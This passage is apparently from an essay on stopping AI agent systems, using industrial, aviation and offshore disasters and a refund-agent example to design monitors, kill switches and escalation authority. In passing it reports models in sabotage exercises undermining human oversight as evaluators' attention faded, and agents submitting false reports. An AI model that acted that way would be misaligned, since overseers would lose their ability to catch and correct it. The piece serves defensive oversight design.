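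The accidents also show that how much authority an automatic trip should have depends on what happens when it is mistaken, so a rule that works in a plant may be dangerous elsewhere. If an SIS closes a feed valve because of a false reading, the company loses production but the vessel is usually safe, so the plant can make its SIS hard to overrule. An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, and a false intervention can be as deadly as the danger it was meant to prevent. The pilots therefore needed to overrule MCAS within seconds.

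Two accidents can't show how often strong automation prevents harm, and Dekker and Woods want designers to make it easier to observe and redirect, not to abolish it. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) extends the argument to AI agents. The presentation summarises Rayo and colleagues' study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated safeguards can fail and mislead the crew. Hidden connections between systems can also make a planned backup fail along with the system it protects.

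### What carries over to AI monitors

The refund company's equivalent of the feed valve is the credential that lets the agents' program make payments. The company could issue credentials that expire after two minutes unless the monitor renews them. Payments would then stop if the monitor crashed or lost its connection, as a plant valve closes when the current fails. The service that issues the credentials should run under an account that the agents cannot reach, and payments should stay on hold until somebody resets the service. Outsiders may also attack the safeguard, as they did when they used the Triton malware against an industrial SIS. Derbyshire notes that the second edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to assess this risk.

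Many organisations seem to lack such a cut-off. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm. In incidents where nobody stopped an agent system although it was feasible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority.

The advice about direct measurement also applies to agents that issue refunds. If their reports are false, a monitor that adds up the reported refunds can be wrong, just as a sensor on a reactor's stirring shaft can show that the shaft is turning after the blades have fallen off. A monitor that reads the company's bank balance will still show the money leaving.

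Setting the trip point is much harder for an AI agent system than for a pressure vessel. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which steel will burst, and every sensor on the vessel measures the same physical quantity. Misconduct has no comparable known limit. A refund to a dishonest customer may have the same amount and timing as a refund to an honest one. The refund company's alarm level is based only on the normal rate of refunds, so it cannot be used to judge whether any particular payment is right.

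The reliability formulas don't transfer well either. They describe equipment that works after each test and then becomes more likely to have failed as time passes. An AI model does not wear out between tests. If it misses a certain kind of fraud today, it will probably miss it tomorrow, and testing it twice as often will not halve the risk. IEC 61511 calls failures that come from design or software "systematic" and says that they "cannot be statistically quantified" as random hardware failures can. A company can still measure how many known frauds its monitor catches, but the result applies only to frauds like the ones in the test.

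Monitors built on the same model are especially likely to fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of wrong refunds and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same refunds, the second monitor adds nothing. HSE describes identical control processors that check each other as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". That guidance concerns industrial computers, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to two copies of one AI model, which have the same training and so the same blind spots. The company should measure how often its monitors miss the same cases before it counts them as separate layers.

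The usual remedy is to use different kinds of monitors. The refund company might combine a simple dollar counter, a check of each refund against the original order, and an AI model that reads the complaints. Any one of them should be able to impose supervised mode. Two-out-of-three voting would be a mistake because the monitors detect different problems. A forged complaint about a real order might trigger only the AI model, and the other two would outvote it. Even one false trip a week from each monitor would cost only 1,500 dollars.

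Plant engineers have been cautious about putting AI inside the automatic shutdown itself. The first edition of IEC 61511 lets a plant use certain general-purpose controllers at SIL 2 based on their past performance, but only if the controllers do not use artificial intelligence. Although that rule predates today's models by two decades, it is still sensible for the refund company to keep the final cut-off simple and have the AI monitor send it a signal. Engineers can then test the cut-off completely, even though they can't completely test the monitor.

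### Events nobody specified

An automatic trigger responds only to conditions that someone specified beforehand. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents come from broken parts in predictable systems. AI systems can learn and adapt, and can cause harm even when every component works as intended.

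*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments in letting Claude run vending machines. In Anthropic's own office, the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost. At the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost more than 1,000 dollars. A careful designer might have written a rule against selling below cost, but probably wouldn't have anticipated the order for live fish.

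A trigger need not describe the cause of the trouble. A high-pressure trip works whether the pressure rose because a valve jammed, somebody added the wrong chemical, or something happened that nobody imagined. Similarly, a 200 dollar limit on losses would have halted the vending business early without any rule about consoles or fish. Designers can also list what the agents may do instead of what they may not. A program that accepts orders only for approved products will reject an order for fish even if nobody anticipated one.

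Barrett and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could lead to a loss. This should help them find dangers that do not involve a broken part. But analysts must still find these dangers in advance and turn them into something a monitor can measure.

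The reply therefore works only where harm shows up in a quantity that someone has thought to limit. It fails when the refund agents pay customers who don't qualify, because those payments are normal in amount and of a permitted kind. Random checks can help here. If 5% of refunds are wrong and staff examine 20 random refunds a minute, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one wrong refund within three minutes. Nobody has to predict the form of the error, but staff have to recognise it on sight and be able to stop the payments.

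## Operators: the power to stop and the reluctance to use it

Random checks protect the refund company only if somebody recognises a wrong refund and then stops the payments. The case for giving that power to the operator on duty is that an operator sees context that a monitor lacks, can choose a mode that fits the problem, and can answer for the decision afterwards. It also assumes that people with the power to stop a machine will use it, but they have often failed to do so.

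### What an operator sees

The vending agent's order for live fish broke no rule, but anyone at the *Wall Street Journal* could have questioned it. Operators also know how their system usually behaves, which helps them tell a real problem from a harmless quirk. But that familiarity can lead them to the wrong explanation, as it did at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) describes the night of the release. An ice-like solid had blocked a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical. Workers warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves into the waste-gas pipes to give the chemical room to expand. Early on 15 November the blockage cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste-gas pipes. At 2:51 a.m. high-pressure alarms sounded in the control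 room.

Staff had seen high pressure there many times. They believed the cause was mostly water collecting in the pipes, and usually fixed it by draining them by hand. An investigator for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later said this "became a normal response". The shift supervisor and another operator went separately to the building, and one of them, probably the supervisor, opened the drain valves. Methyl mercaptan came out and killed him.

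Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors set off alarms on the control panel. The operator acknowledged them but was concentrating on the pressure, and afterwards he did not remember them. About 40 minutes passed before the control room understood how serious the leak was. By then several workers had run into the building without breathing equipment to help a colleague who had called on the radio. Four people died in all.

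Detectors had set off 32 gas alarms in the control room in the previous 17 hours, and staff associated them with the work on the blocked pipe. People can smell methyl mercaptan at one five-thousandth of the legal exposure limit, so workers smelled it every day without being harmed. The investigators attributed the accident to flawed engineering and inadequate safeguards, not to careless operators, and noted that the gas alarms appeared only on the control panel, with no lights or sirens in the building.

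An operator of refund agents could make the same kind of mistake. If refunds surge after every holiday sale, the operator will probably blame the next surge on the most recent sale. A monitor with a fixed limit of $45,000 a minute will trip anyway. Monitors can also be better at spotting gradual drift, in which an agent takes one reasonable step after another until it commits a violation. Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Operators are most useful when the evidence isn't in the monitor's data.

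### Choosing how much to stop

An operator can fit the response to the problem. If only shoe refunds are going wrong, the operator can hold those and leave the rest alone, whereas a monitor can only trigger responses that somebody has already prepared.

A milder response also requires less certainty. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, L the loss that acting now would prevent if so, and C the loss that a false trip would cause. Acting is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L).

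If every refund is wrong, supervised mode prevents a loss of $29,000 in its first minute, because even careless reviewers can release only $1,000 of the $30,000. Switching to supervised mode when there is no fault costs $500. The operator should therefore switch whenever the chance of a fault this bad is above 1.7%. If a fault would affect only a tenth of refunds, the threshold rises to about 15%.

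A mistaken shutdown costs 20,000 dollars. If shutting down stops the payments just one minute sooner, the operator needs to be at least 40% sure that every refund is wrong to justify it. If the alternative is to let payments run during a 15-minute investigation, the operator needs to be only about 4% sure.

Choosing well takes knowledge that the operator may not have. At La Porte, switching off the one pump that was feeding the leak greatly slowed the release, but staff did so only after about three hours. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they might have seen that the storage tank's level was falling if they had analyzed its data earlier. The emergency plan relied on the shift supervisor for this kind of expertise, but he was dead, and both of his designated backups worked day shifts. Later, responders asked the operator at the control panel to draw maps of the building, which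 took him away from the data.

A company should therefore decide in advance what operators will do when they can't identify the fault. For the refund company, the obvious choice is supervised mode, since it causes little disruption and gives operators time to find out more.

### Answering for the decision

When anyone can stop a machine, it may be impossible to find out who did. Perez cites court cases against two American department stores, Saks and Nordstrom, to show how open access to an escalator's stop button makes responsibility hard to trace. If the refund company gives each operator a personal login, it will know who stopped the agents and can ask why.

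Whether it is fair to hold the operator responsible depends on what the operator could have done. Elish and Hwang, who studied accountability in automated aviation, coined the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose work Perez discusses, adopt the term and warn that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop even when that person cannot intervene effectively.

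A refund reviewer could easily end up in this position. At one refund a minute, the reviewer releases 480 payments in an eight-hour shift. If a forged complaint looks exactly like a genuine one, the reviewer's approval doesn't make the payment safer and only gives the company somebody to blame. Accountability is a reason to give operators this authority only where they have enough time and information to decide, and a control that works.

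### Three ways to grant the power

Lawmakers and regulators have granted the power to stop in very different ways. An escalator has a red stop button that anyone present may press. The danger is usually plain to see, and stopping it is usually safe. But an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance, so London's railway byelaws make it an offence to use an emergency system without reasonable cause.

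Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. The fear had some basis, since one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

The second kind of power is narrower. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised an employee's right to refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but this right does not let them stop the plant. Federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", so the worker who sees the danger may have no authority to shut the plant down.

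California tried to close this gap after a chemical release and fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012. The state held 26 hearings and meetings on new rules in 2014 and 2015, according to CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017). The resulting regulation, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, took effect in October 2017. It lets every employee, including contractors' staff, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Employees may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, who may order one. The employer must document each recommendation and shutdown. The department's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), a proposal to amend other parts of the regulation, would keep these powers.

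| Rule | Who holds the power | What they may do | Equivalent at the refund company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator button | Anyone present | Stop the machine at once | Any employee may put the agents into supervised mode |
| *Whirlpool* | Any employee | Refuse a dangerous task | A reviewer may refuse to release a payment |
| California, recommendation | Any refinery employee or contractor's employee | Recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge | Any employee may ask the operator to stop the agents, and the company records the request |
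| California, order | The qualified operator in charge of the unit | Shut down all or part of the process | The operator may impose any degraded mode |

The company would have to adopt these powers voluntarily, because the *Whirlpool* right covers physical danger and a wrong refund endangers nobody. Clear permission still matters. Perez analysed incidents of AI harm in which somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. In cases of economic harm, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop it, rather than the technical means.

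The company could safely give all its staff the first of the four powers. If they misused it 219 times a year, as passengers did on that British railway, the false trips into supervised mode would cost 109,500 dollars, less than the company would lose in four minutes of wrong refunds. As many false trips into shutdown mode would cost nearly 4.4 million dollars, so the company has good reason to reserve that power for the operator and let everyone else recommend a shutdown.

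A button that anyone can press would also help when the person who sees the danger has no account on the system. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no login and doesn't know how the system works. A red button on the oven would solve the problem.

### Powers that people left unused

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, according to Perez. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

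The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reported that the person just ahead of the rider had pressed the button.

The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to prove it. Many riders would have learned about the button from news of the death anyway, and the second accident happened right behind somebody who could reach it. The first accident was also unusual. Perez cites research by Philpot and colleagues, who studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. Even at Davis, two people tried to free the man by hand, but they apparently did not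 think of the button.

People with a clear role may find it easier to act. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes how a rider fell face first on a moving escalator and security staff at the bottom quickly switched it off. This is a single case, but it suggests that operators have an advantage over passers-by, because they know that stopping the machine is part of their job.

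Airline pilots have clear authority to abandon a landing, but they rarely use it even when policy requires them to. As an aircraft descends to land, it must meet set criteria by a certain height. If it does not, the approach is unstable, and airline policy requires the pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. About 4% of approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), and pilots go around on only about 3% of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, 400 would be unstable, and pilots would abandon 12 of them.

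AIN's *The Case for Go-arounds* (2017) says that airline pilots choose to continue unstable approaches "with overwhelming frequency". They can hardly be indifferent to the risk, since they are on board. Most unstable approaches presumably still end in a safe landing, and each safe landing may make the rule requiring a go-around seem more cautious than it needs to be. The article also reports that a study found fault with how managers oversee go-arounds.

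The 3% figure measures compliance, not whether the other 97% of decisions were mistakes. A go-around has its own risks, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* acknowledges. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes a 16-year study of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway. Going around could have prevented 83% of them. However, just over half followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so following the rule on approaches perfectly would not have prevented those.

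The refund operator is in a similar position to the pilots. Stopping the agents immediately and visibly delays customers, while carrying on usually turns out fine. The operator also lacks the pilots' personal stake in avoiding an accident.

### Automation bias, fading attention and false alarms

Even an operator who is willing to stop an agent may not notice that something is wrong. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and overrule a machine that is right. At the refund company, automation bias would lead reviewers to approve wrong payments because an agent proposed them, and algorithm aversion would lead them to reject good ones.

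Attention also fades when people watch a process that rarely needs them. Perez points out that this applies to anyone who supervises a system as a last line of defence. The problem gets worse as agents improve. If 5% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 480 a day will see 24 errors a day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer will see about one error every two days.

Each false alarm also makes it more tempting to dismiss the next alarm, and even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a serious fault affects the refund agents during one hour in every 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours it will produce about one real alarm and ten false ones, so an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right ten times out of eleven. The staff at La Porte had heard 32 gas alarms in 17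 hours before the ones that mattered most.

Approval fatigue combines these problems. People who must approve a long stream of requests start approving them out of habit. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that nobody can audit agents at the speed they work, so human reviewers become a "rubber stamp". Tidwell wants people to audit the rules that govern the agents and to step in only when an agent does something unusual, but gives no measurements to support this view.

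Some experimental evidence supports this. Perez describes sabotage exercises that Benton and colleagues published in 2024, in which AI models undermined the human oversight that was supposed to catch them. The models succeeded partly through skill and partly because the evaluators came to trust them and stopped paying close attention. Such exercises cannot show how quickly attention fades in an ordinary office, or how often agents would exploit the lapse.

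Inattentive reviewers would also weaken the refund company's four-level plan. One condition for leaving supervised mode is that reviewers pass 50 refunds in a row. Suppose 10% of refunds are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten errors reject 9% of what they see, so their chance of passing 50 in a row is 0.91^50, or just under 1%. Reviewers who catch only three out of ten errors reject 3%, and their chance is about 22%. The worse the reviewers are, the more easily the agents pass the test, so the plan's other condition, that the operator must find the cause, is essential.

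Many official policies rely on human supervisors without addressing these difficulties. Perez reports that Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies make such algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a human check that people cannot perform. Crootof, Kaminski and Price similarly warn that combining people with machines "can exacerbate the worst of each". They urge policymakers to specify what the person is there to do before requiring one.

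These findings weigh most heavily against requiring reviewers to approve every action indefinitely. The refund company's supervised mode lasts at most 15 minutes, so each reviewer sees about 15 refunds. With so few to check and a reason to suspect them, reviewers are likely to be much more alert than in the seventh hour of a routine shift. Even if they review carelessly, the mode ends within 15 minutes.

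### What makes operators act

Ordinary training does not seem to be enough. DuPont's staff had taken a computer course on methyl mercaptan, with a quiz. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the course advised them to wear breathing equipment when responding to a gas alarm and not to rely on smell to find leaks. In practice, workers investigated alarms without the equipment and relied on smell, because they had learned from daily experience that they could ignore the advice.

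Training is more likely to work if operators practice stopping the agents. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are when approaching an escalator. The refund operator could go further and put the agents into supervised mode for one minute at the start of every shift. The operator would then know how the control feels and what happens next, and would have one less reason to hesitate in a real problem.

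The company can also test its reviewers by adding, say, ten refunds it knows are wrong to each reviewer's daily queue and blocking payment on any that get approved. If a reviewer catches only three, the company learns that its human check is weak before it has to depend on it. The test refunds also give reviewers something to find on days when the agents make no mistakes, which may help keep them alert.

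Protection from blame matters because good decisions to stop will often look like errors afterwards. The refund operator should impose supervised mode whenever there is more than a 1.7% chance that every refund is wrong. An operator who does so each time the chance is 2% will be mistaken 49 times out of 50 and will still save the company money. If a manager treats each false alarm as a failure, operators will learn to wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the company may have lost far more than 500 dollars.

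Pay can have the same effect as a reprimand. The Board found that the bonus scheme at La Porte may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, incidents and near misses. The California Department of Industrial Relations requires refineries to assess their safety culture at least every five years, including whether incentive schemes discourage people from reporting hazards. Refineries must also let workers report hazards anonymously and must answer written reports within 30 days. The refund company should avoid paying its operators by the number of refunds the agents complete.

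A duty to stop the agents protects operators better than permission to stop them. An operator who is only permitted to stop the agents has to justify doing so, perhaps to a manager who disagrees. If the rules require operators to switch the agents to supervised mode whenever more than 2% of refunds exceed what the customer paid, an operator who does so is following instructions, and anyone who objects should take it up with whoever set the threshold.

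Go-arounds show that a duty to stop achieves little by itself. Pilots are required to abandon an unstable approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time. The Flight Safety Foundation's study recommended an extra decision point during the approach, according to AIN, and Perez notes that the industry has added automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Managers also have to check whether people obey. Whenever a trigger appears and nobody acts, the refund company should review the case as carefully as it reviews a false trip.

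A company cannot write a duty to stop for a problem nobody has foreseen. For example, a clerk may notice that twenty complaints from different customers contain the same odd phrase, although every amount is normal and no alarm has sounded. The company therefore also needs to keep the option for clerks to stop the system on suspicion, and to thank a clerk who uses it even if the phrase turns out to come from a template on a consumer advice website.

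## Incident command and the powers kept for executives

After a clerk or an operator stops the refund agents, someone has to run the response and decide how long the company can do without the agents. Emergency services in the United States give these two jobs to different people. Under the Incident Command System (ICS), one commander directs the response, while the officials above that commander set its aims and limits but don't run operations.

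### One commander at a time

Fire services in California developed the Incident Command System (ICS) in the 1970s, after crews from many agencies struggled to work together against a series of wildfires. According to the International Association of Chiefs of Police's *Incident Command Glossary* (2024), the incident commander has "overall authority and responsibility for conducting incident operations", which includes setting objectives and ordering or releasing people and equipment.

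The first qualified person to arrive takes command, whatever their rank. Guidance from American Public University advises announcing who has taken command and where the command post is. A more senior officer who arrives later doesn't take over automatically. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), calls for a briefing whenever command changes hands, and for everyone working on the incident to be told of the change. Firefighters should therefore always know who is in charge, even after several changes of command.

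ICS also limits how many people one supervisor directs, usually to between three and seven. A commander with 30 responders might direct five group leaders, who each direct five others. Everyone reports to only one supervisor. The safety officer is a partial exception, because they may stop an unsafe act without first asking the commander.

FEMA's *Incident Management Handbook* calls the system's 14 management characteristics "proven". The evidence is mostly long experience, because researchers can't rerun the same wildfire under a different chain of command to compare the results.

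### The executive's letter

A mayor or agency head is responsible for the response but doesn't direct it. *ICS Overview for Executives/Senior Officials* (2013), a set of training slides, lists what these officials give the commander: policy, mission, strategic direction and authority. It also includes a warning that nobody may bypass the chain of command. If a mayor wants crews to evacuate the hospital before the school, the mayor has to tell the commander, not the crews.

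An incident commander often receives authority by letter. FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview* says a commander needs a formal delegation when an incident is outside their jurisdiction or exceeds their existing authority, or when the law requires one. The letter should cover legal and financial limits, priorities, reporting, political implications and public information, and specify what the commander must achieve before handing over or leaving.

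FEMA's *Delegation of Authority* allows a spoken delegation but prefers a written one. The delegation lasts until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or the executive removes the commander for just cause. The executive keeps ultimate responsibility throughout.

The director of the refund company could write such a letter to its operators. It might let the operator on duty impose any degraded mode without asking, and spend up to $25,000 on extra staff. The operator would have to call the director within ten minutes of changing modes and leave press statements to the director's office. The letter would also rank protecting customers' money above clearing the queue, so that an operator under pressure doesn't have to guess which matters more.

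By signing, the director would keep authority over the thresholds and the power to replace the operator, but would give up any veto over individual moves. A director who disliked how a shutdown was going could put somebody else in command, but would break the arrangement by phoning an engineer and quietly having the payments switched back on.

### What software teams changed

Companies that run large online services adapted ICS for outages. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a commander who keeps every job they have not delegated. An operations team works on the fault, and only that team may change the system. Other people handle communications and planning. A commander who hands over must stay until the successor has clearly accepted the role.

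The book contrasts this with a fictional outage in which managers keep pressing the on-call engineer for updates. Meanwhile, a colleague trying to help changes the system without telling anyone and makes the outage worse.

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, addresses rank more directly in its published training. During a major incident, the commander outranks everyone on the call, including the chief executive. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks whether they wish to take command. The executive must then either take responsibility for the whole response or stop giving orders. Commanders also propose an action and ask only for strong objections, because waiting for agreement takes too long.

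ICS needs one further change for AI agents. The refund company owns its agents, profits from their work and can stop them at any time, whereas a fire department earns nothing from a fire and can't switch it off. The company's executives may therefore want a slow response, which makes it both more important and harder to keep them out of the first few minutes.

### What only an executive can weigh

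Executives still need some of the authority because they are responsible for all of the company's services, while an operator sees only one. Suppose shutdown mode lasts a day and complaints keep arriving at 600 a minute. If 20 staff worked around the clock, each handling one refund a minute, they would get through 28,800 of the 864,000 requests, leaving more than 835,000 customers waiting. Some would call their banks to reverse the original payments, others would fill the sales department's telephone lines, and the company might miss legal deadlines for refunds. The operator cannot compare these harms with the risk of restarting and has no authority over most of the affected departments.

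Executives can also accept a large loss on the company's behalf, hire 200 temporary staff, or borrow money to cover late refunds. An operator may hesitate over a decision that costs the company more than the operator earns in a year, even if it's obviously right.

Finally, regulators, courts and the public expect an answer from someone who speaks for the organisation. The night operator's promise that the fault won't recur is worth little, because the operator can't pay for the repair.

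But executives are far from the system, hard to reach quickly and responsible for its revenue. The two worst offshore oil disasters show how much each of these problems matters, and in both, the people on site also hesitated to use powers they had.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Occidental Petroleum ran it and a neighbouring platform, Claymore. Texaco ran a third, Tartan. Gas pipelines joined both neighbours to Piper Alpha, and all three sent oil ashore through a shared main line.

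On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. The permits for that job and for other work on the same pump were kept in separate places. When the second pump stopped at 9:45 p.m., the night shift found only one of the permits and tried to start the first pump. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded at about ten o'clock.

The control room operator pressed the emergency stop before escaping and did not need anyone's approval to do so. This stopped production on the platform and signalled the valves on its wells and pipelines to close. However, Sylvester-Evans (1990) notes in *Background*, a summary of evidence to the public inquiry, that the valve on the main oil line may not have closed fully. Oil that the other platforms were still pumping could then have flowed back towards the fire.

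By about 10:20, the managers of Claymore and Tartan knew that Piper Alpha was burning. They kept producing and waited for orders from shore. At 10:20 the fire burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, which released about three tonnes of gas a second at first, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Tartan shut down its gas pipeline at about 10:30. A second gas pipeline burst at 10:50, and the one from Claymore at 11:20. By then Claymore's manager had received the order to stop and had begun to release the pressure in the line, but had not finished. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 survived.

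Claymore's manager already had trigger authority over the installation and did not need the order. After a drilling rig called *Sea Gem* collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 people, the inquiry recommended that every rig have a "'master' or unquestioned authority". A 1971 law then required a registered manager to be in charge of each offshore installation. In the National Academies workshop record *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), the survivor Steve Rae says that Claymore's manager nevertheless chose to wait for permission from Occidental's emergency centre on shore.

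One plausible reason is that Piper Alpha's output had been worth about 5 million dollars a day at its peak, so a manager who closed a platform needlessly would have had a lot to explain. Asking was also harder than usual because the explosion had knocked out the systems on Piper Alpha, the centre of the field's communications.

How much harm the delay did is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Rae believes the fire might have burned itself out if the other platforms had stopped supplying it. The public inquiry, under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, was more cautious. The gas pipelines were already full and under pressure. By Sylvester-Evans's figures, Tartan's held 450 tonnes and Claymore's 260, and emptying them safely would have taken hours, so a faster decision about gas would probably have changed little. Stopping the oil sooner might have delayed the rupture at 10:20. A few extra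 minutes could have helped people trying to get off the platform, but nobody can work out how many of them would have lived.

Occidental's executives had more time. A report they commissioned in 1986, two years before the disaster, had warned that the gas pipelines would take hours to empty and that a fire fed by them would be almost impossible to fight. Rae adds that the platform normally closed for several weeks in summer while crews tested its safety valves, but that the company kept it running in 1988 for the income. Only executives could have approved a long closure or a costly redesign.

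In his 1990 report on the disaster, Lord Cullen found that senior managers had also been too easily satisfied that the permit system was working, because they took the absence of complaints as a sign that it was. In *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident*, Paté-Cornell (1993) traces most of the errors behind the disaster to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture.

### Deepwater Horizon

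Claymore's manager had clear authority but didn't use it. While the Deepwater Horizon rig was on fire, the people who wanted to act had to find out whose permission they needed.

Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that BP had hired from its owner, Transocean, to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. A long pipe connected it to a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on top of the well. If the crew lost control of the well, they could press an emergency disconnect button, which was supposed to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig so it could move away.

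According to the US Coast Guard's investigation, Transocean's offshore installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the captain commanded it when it was travelling or in an emergency. The Coast Guard found that the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had allowed this arrangement because of a clerical error in classifying the rig. The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because during an emergency at the well both people met the conditions for command. Nobody made the declaration required to pass command to the captain.

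On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas pushed drilling mud up the pipe and onto the rig floor. The first explosion followed six to eight minutes later, at about 9:49 p.m. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that the drill crew should have sent the flow overboard and used the preventer's cutting blades to close the well. The crew had controls for the preventer on the rig floor and did close some of its other valves. The commission suggested that they may not have realised how serious the flow was. They also had little time and inadequate training for such an emergency.

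After the explosion, the supervisor responsible for the preventer reached the controls on the bridge. According to the commission, the chief engineer asked the supervisor whether he had disconnected the rig, and the supervisor replied that he needed permission. A Transocean manager visiting from shore said yes. Somebody then shouted that only the installation manager could approve it. The installation manager, who had just reached the bridge dazed and partly blinded by the blast, gave the order. The Coast Guard found that the captain had also asked the installation manager for permission.

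The supervisor pressed the button at about 9:56, roughly seven minutes after the first explosion. The lights on the panel changed, but the rig stayed attached. It burned for two days and sank. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days, spilling nearly 5 million barrels of oil.

The argument on the bridge probably made little difference, because the explosions had probably already cut the cables that carried the signal to the seabed. The preventer also had an automatic backup that should have closed the well once it lost contact with the rig. Investigators disagree about when the cutting blades closed, but the blades could not seal the well because the drill pipe had bent out of position. The minutes before the explosion mattered much more, and the drill crew did not need an executive's permission to use the preventer then.

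But the confusion was harmless only because the button was already useless. If the cables had still worked, a delay of several minutes could have decided whether the rig got away. The visiting manager was probably the most senior Transocean employee in the room, yet his approval settled nothing, because the rules gave him no role in the decision. Under ICS, the captain would have announced that he was taking command, and everyone would have known whom to ask.

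Since 2013, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which oversees offshore drilling, has required companies to identify one person on each facility with "ultimate work authority". Everyone aboard must know who that is. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

The two disasters also weaken the claim that executives answer for what happens. American prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, then dropped those charges in 2015, about three years later. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence. After Piper Alpha, a judge in a civil case blamed two workers who had died in the disaster. The companies did pay heavily, with Occidental and its insurers giving survivors and families $220 million and the Gulf spill costing BP about $70 billion by 2018.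 Even so, an operator has good reason to doubt that "the executive keeps ultimate responsibility" will mean much in court.

### The price of waiting for an answer

Whether a decision can wait depends on what the system does in the meantime. Suppose the refund operator thinks there is a 10% chance that every refund is wrong. Shutting the agents down at once has a 90% chance of wasting $20,000, so its expected cost is $18,000. Asking a director first could avoid that waste, but the agents would keep paying out $30,000 a minute while the operator waited, an expected loss of $3,000 a minute. Even a director who always made the right choice would have to answer within six minutes to be worth asking.

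More generally, let p be the chance that the fault is real, r the loss per minute if it is, and C the loss from a false trip. Waiting w minutes for a perfect decision is worthwhile only if w < (1 − p)C/(pr).

The operator can lower r by restricting the agents. In supervised mode, even careless reviewers release only 1,000 dollars a minute, so by the same formula the director could take three hours to decide. The company's plan ends supervised mode after 15 minutes, however, and moves the agents to read-only access. They then pay out nothing, which gives the director up to four more hours. A quick, cheap restriction by the operator therefore gives the executive time to make the expensive decision properly.

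| Decision | What an hour's delay would mean | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payments that may be wrong | Up to 1.8 million dollars paid out in error | Monitor or operator |
| Warn people in immediate danger | They can't protect themselves | Operator |
| Keep the whole refund service closed for days | About 35,000 more customers in the queue, but no wrong payments | Executive |
| Run the agents with a known fault | The agents stay restricted for another hour | Executive, in writing |
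| Notify regulators and the public | Usually little, if nobody is in immediate danger | Executive |

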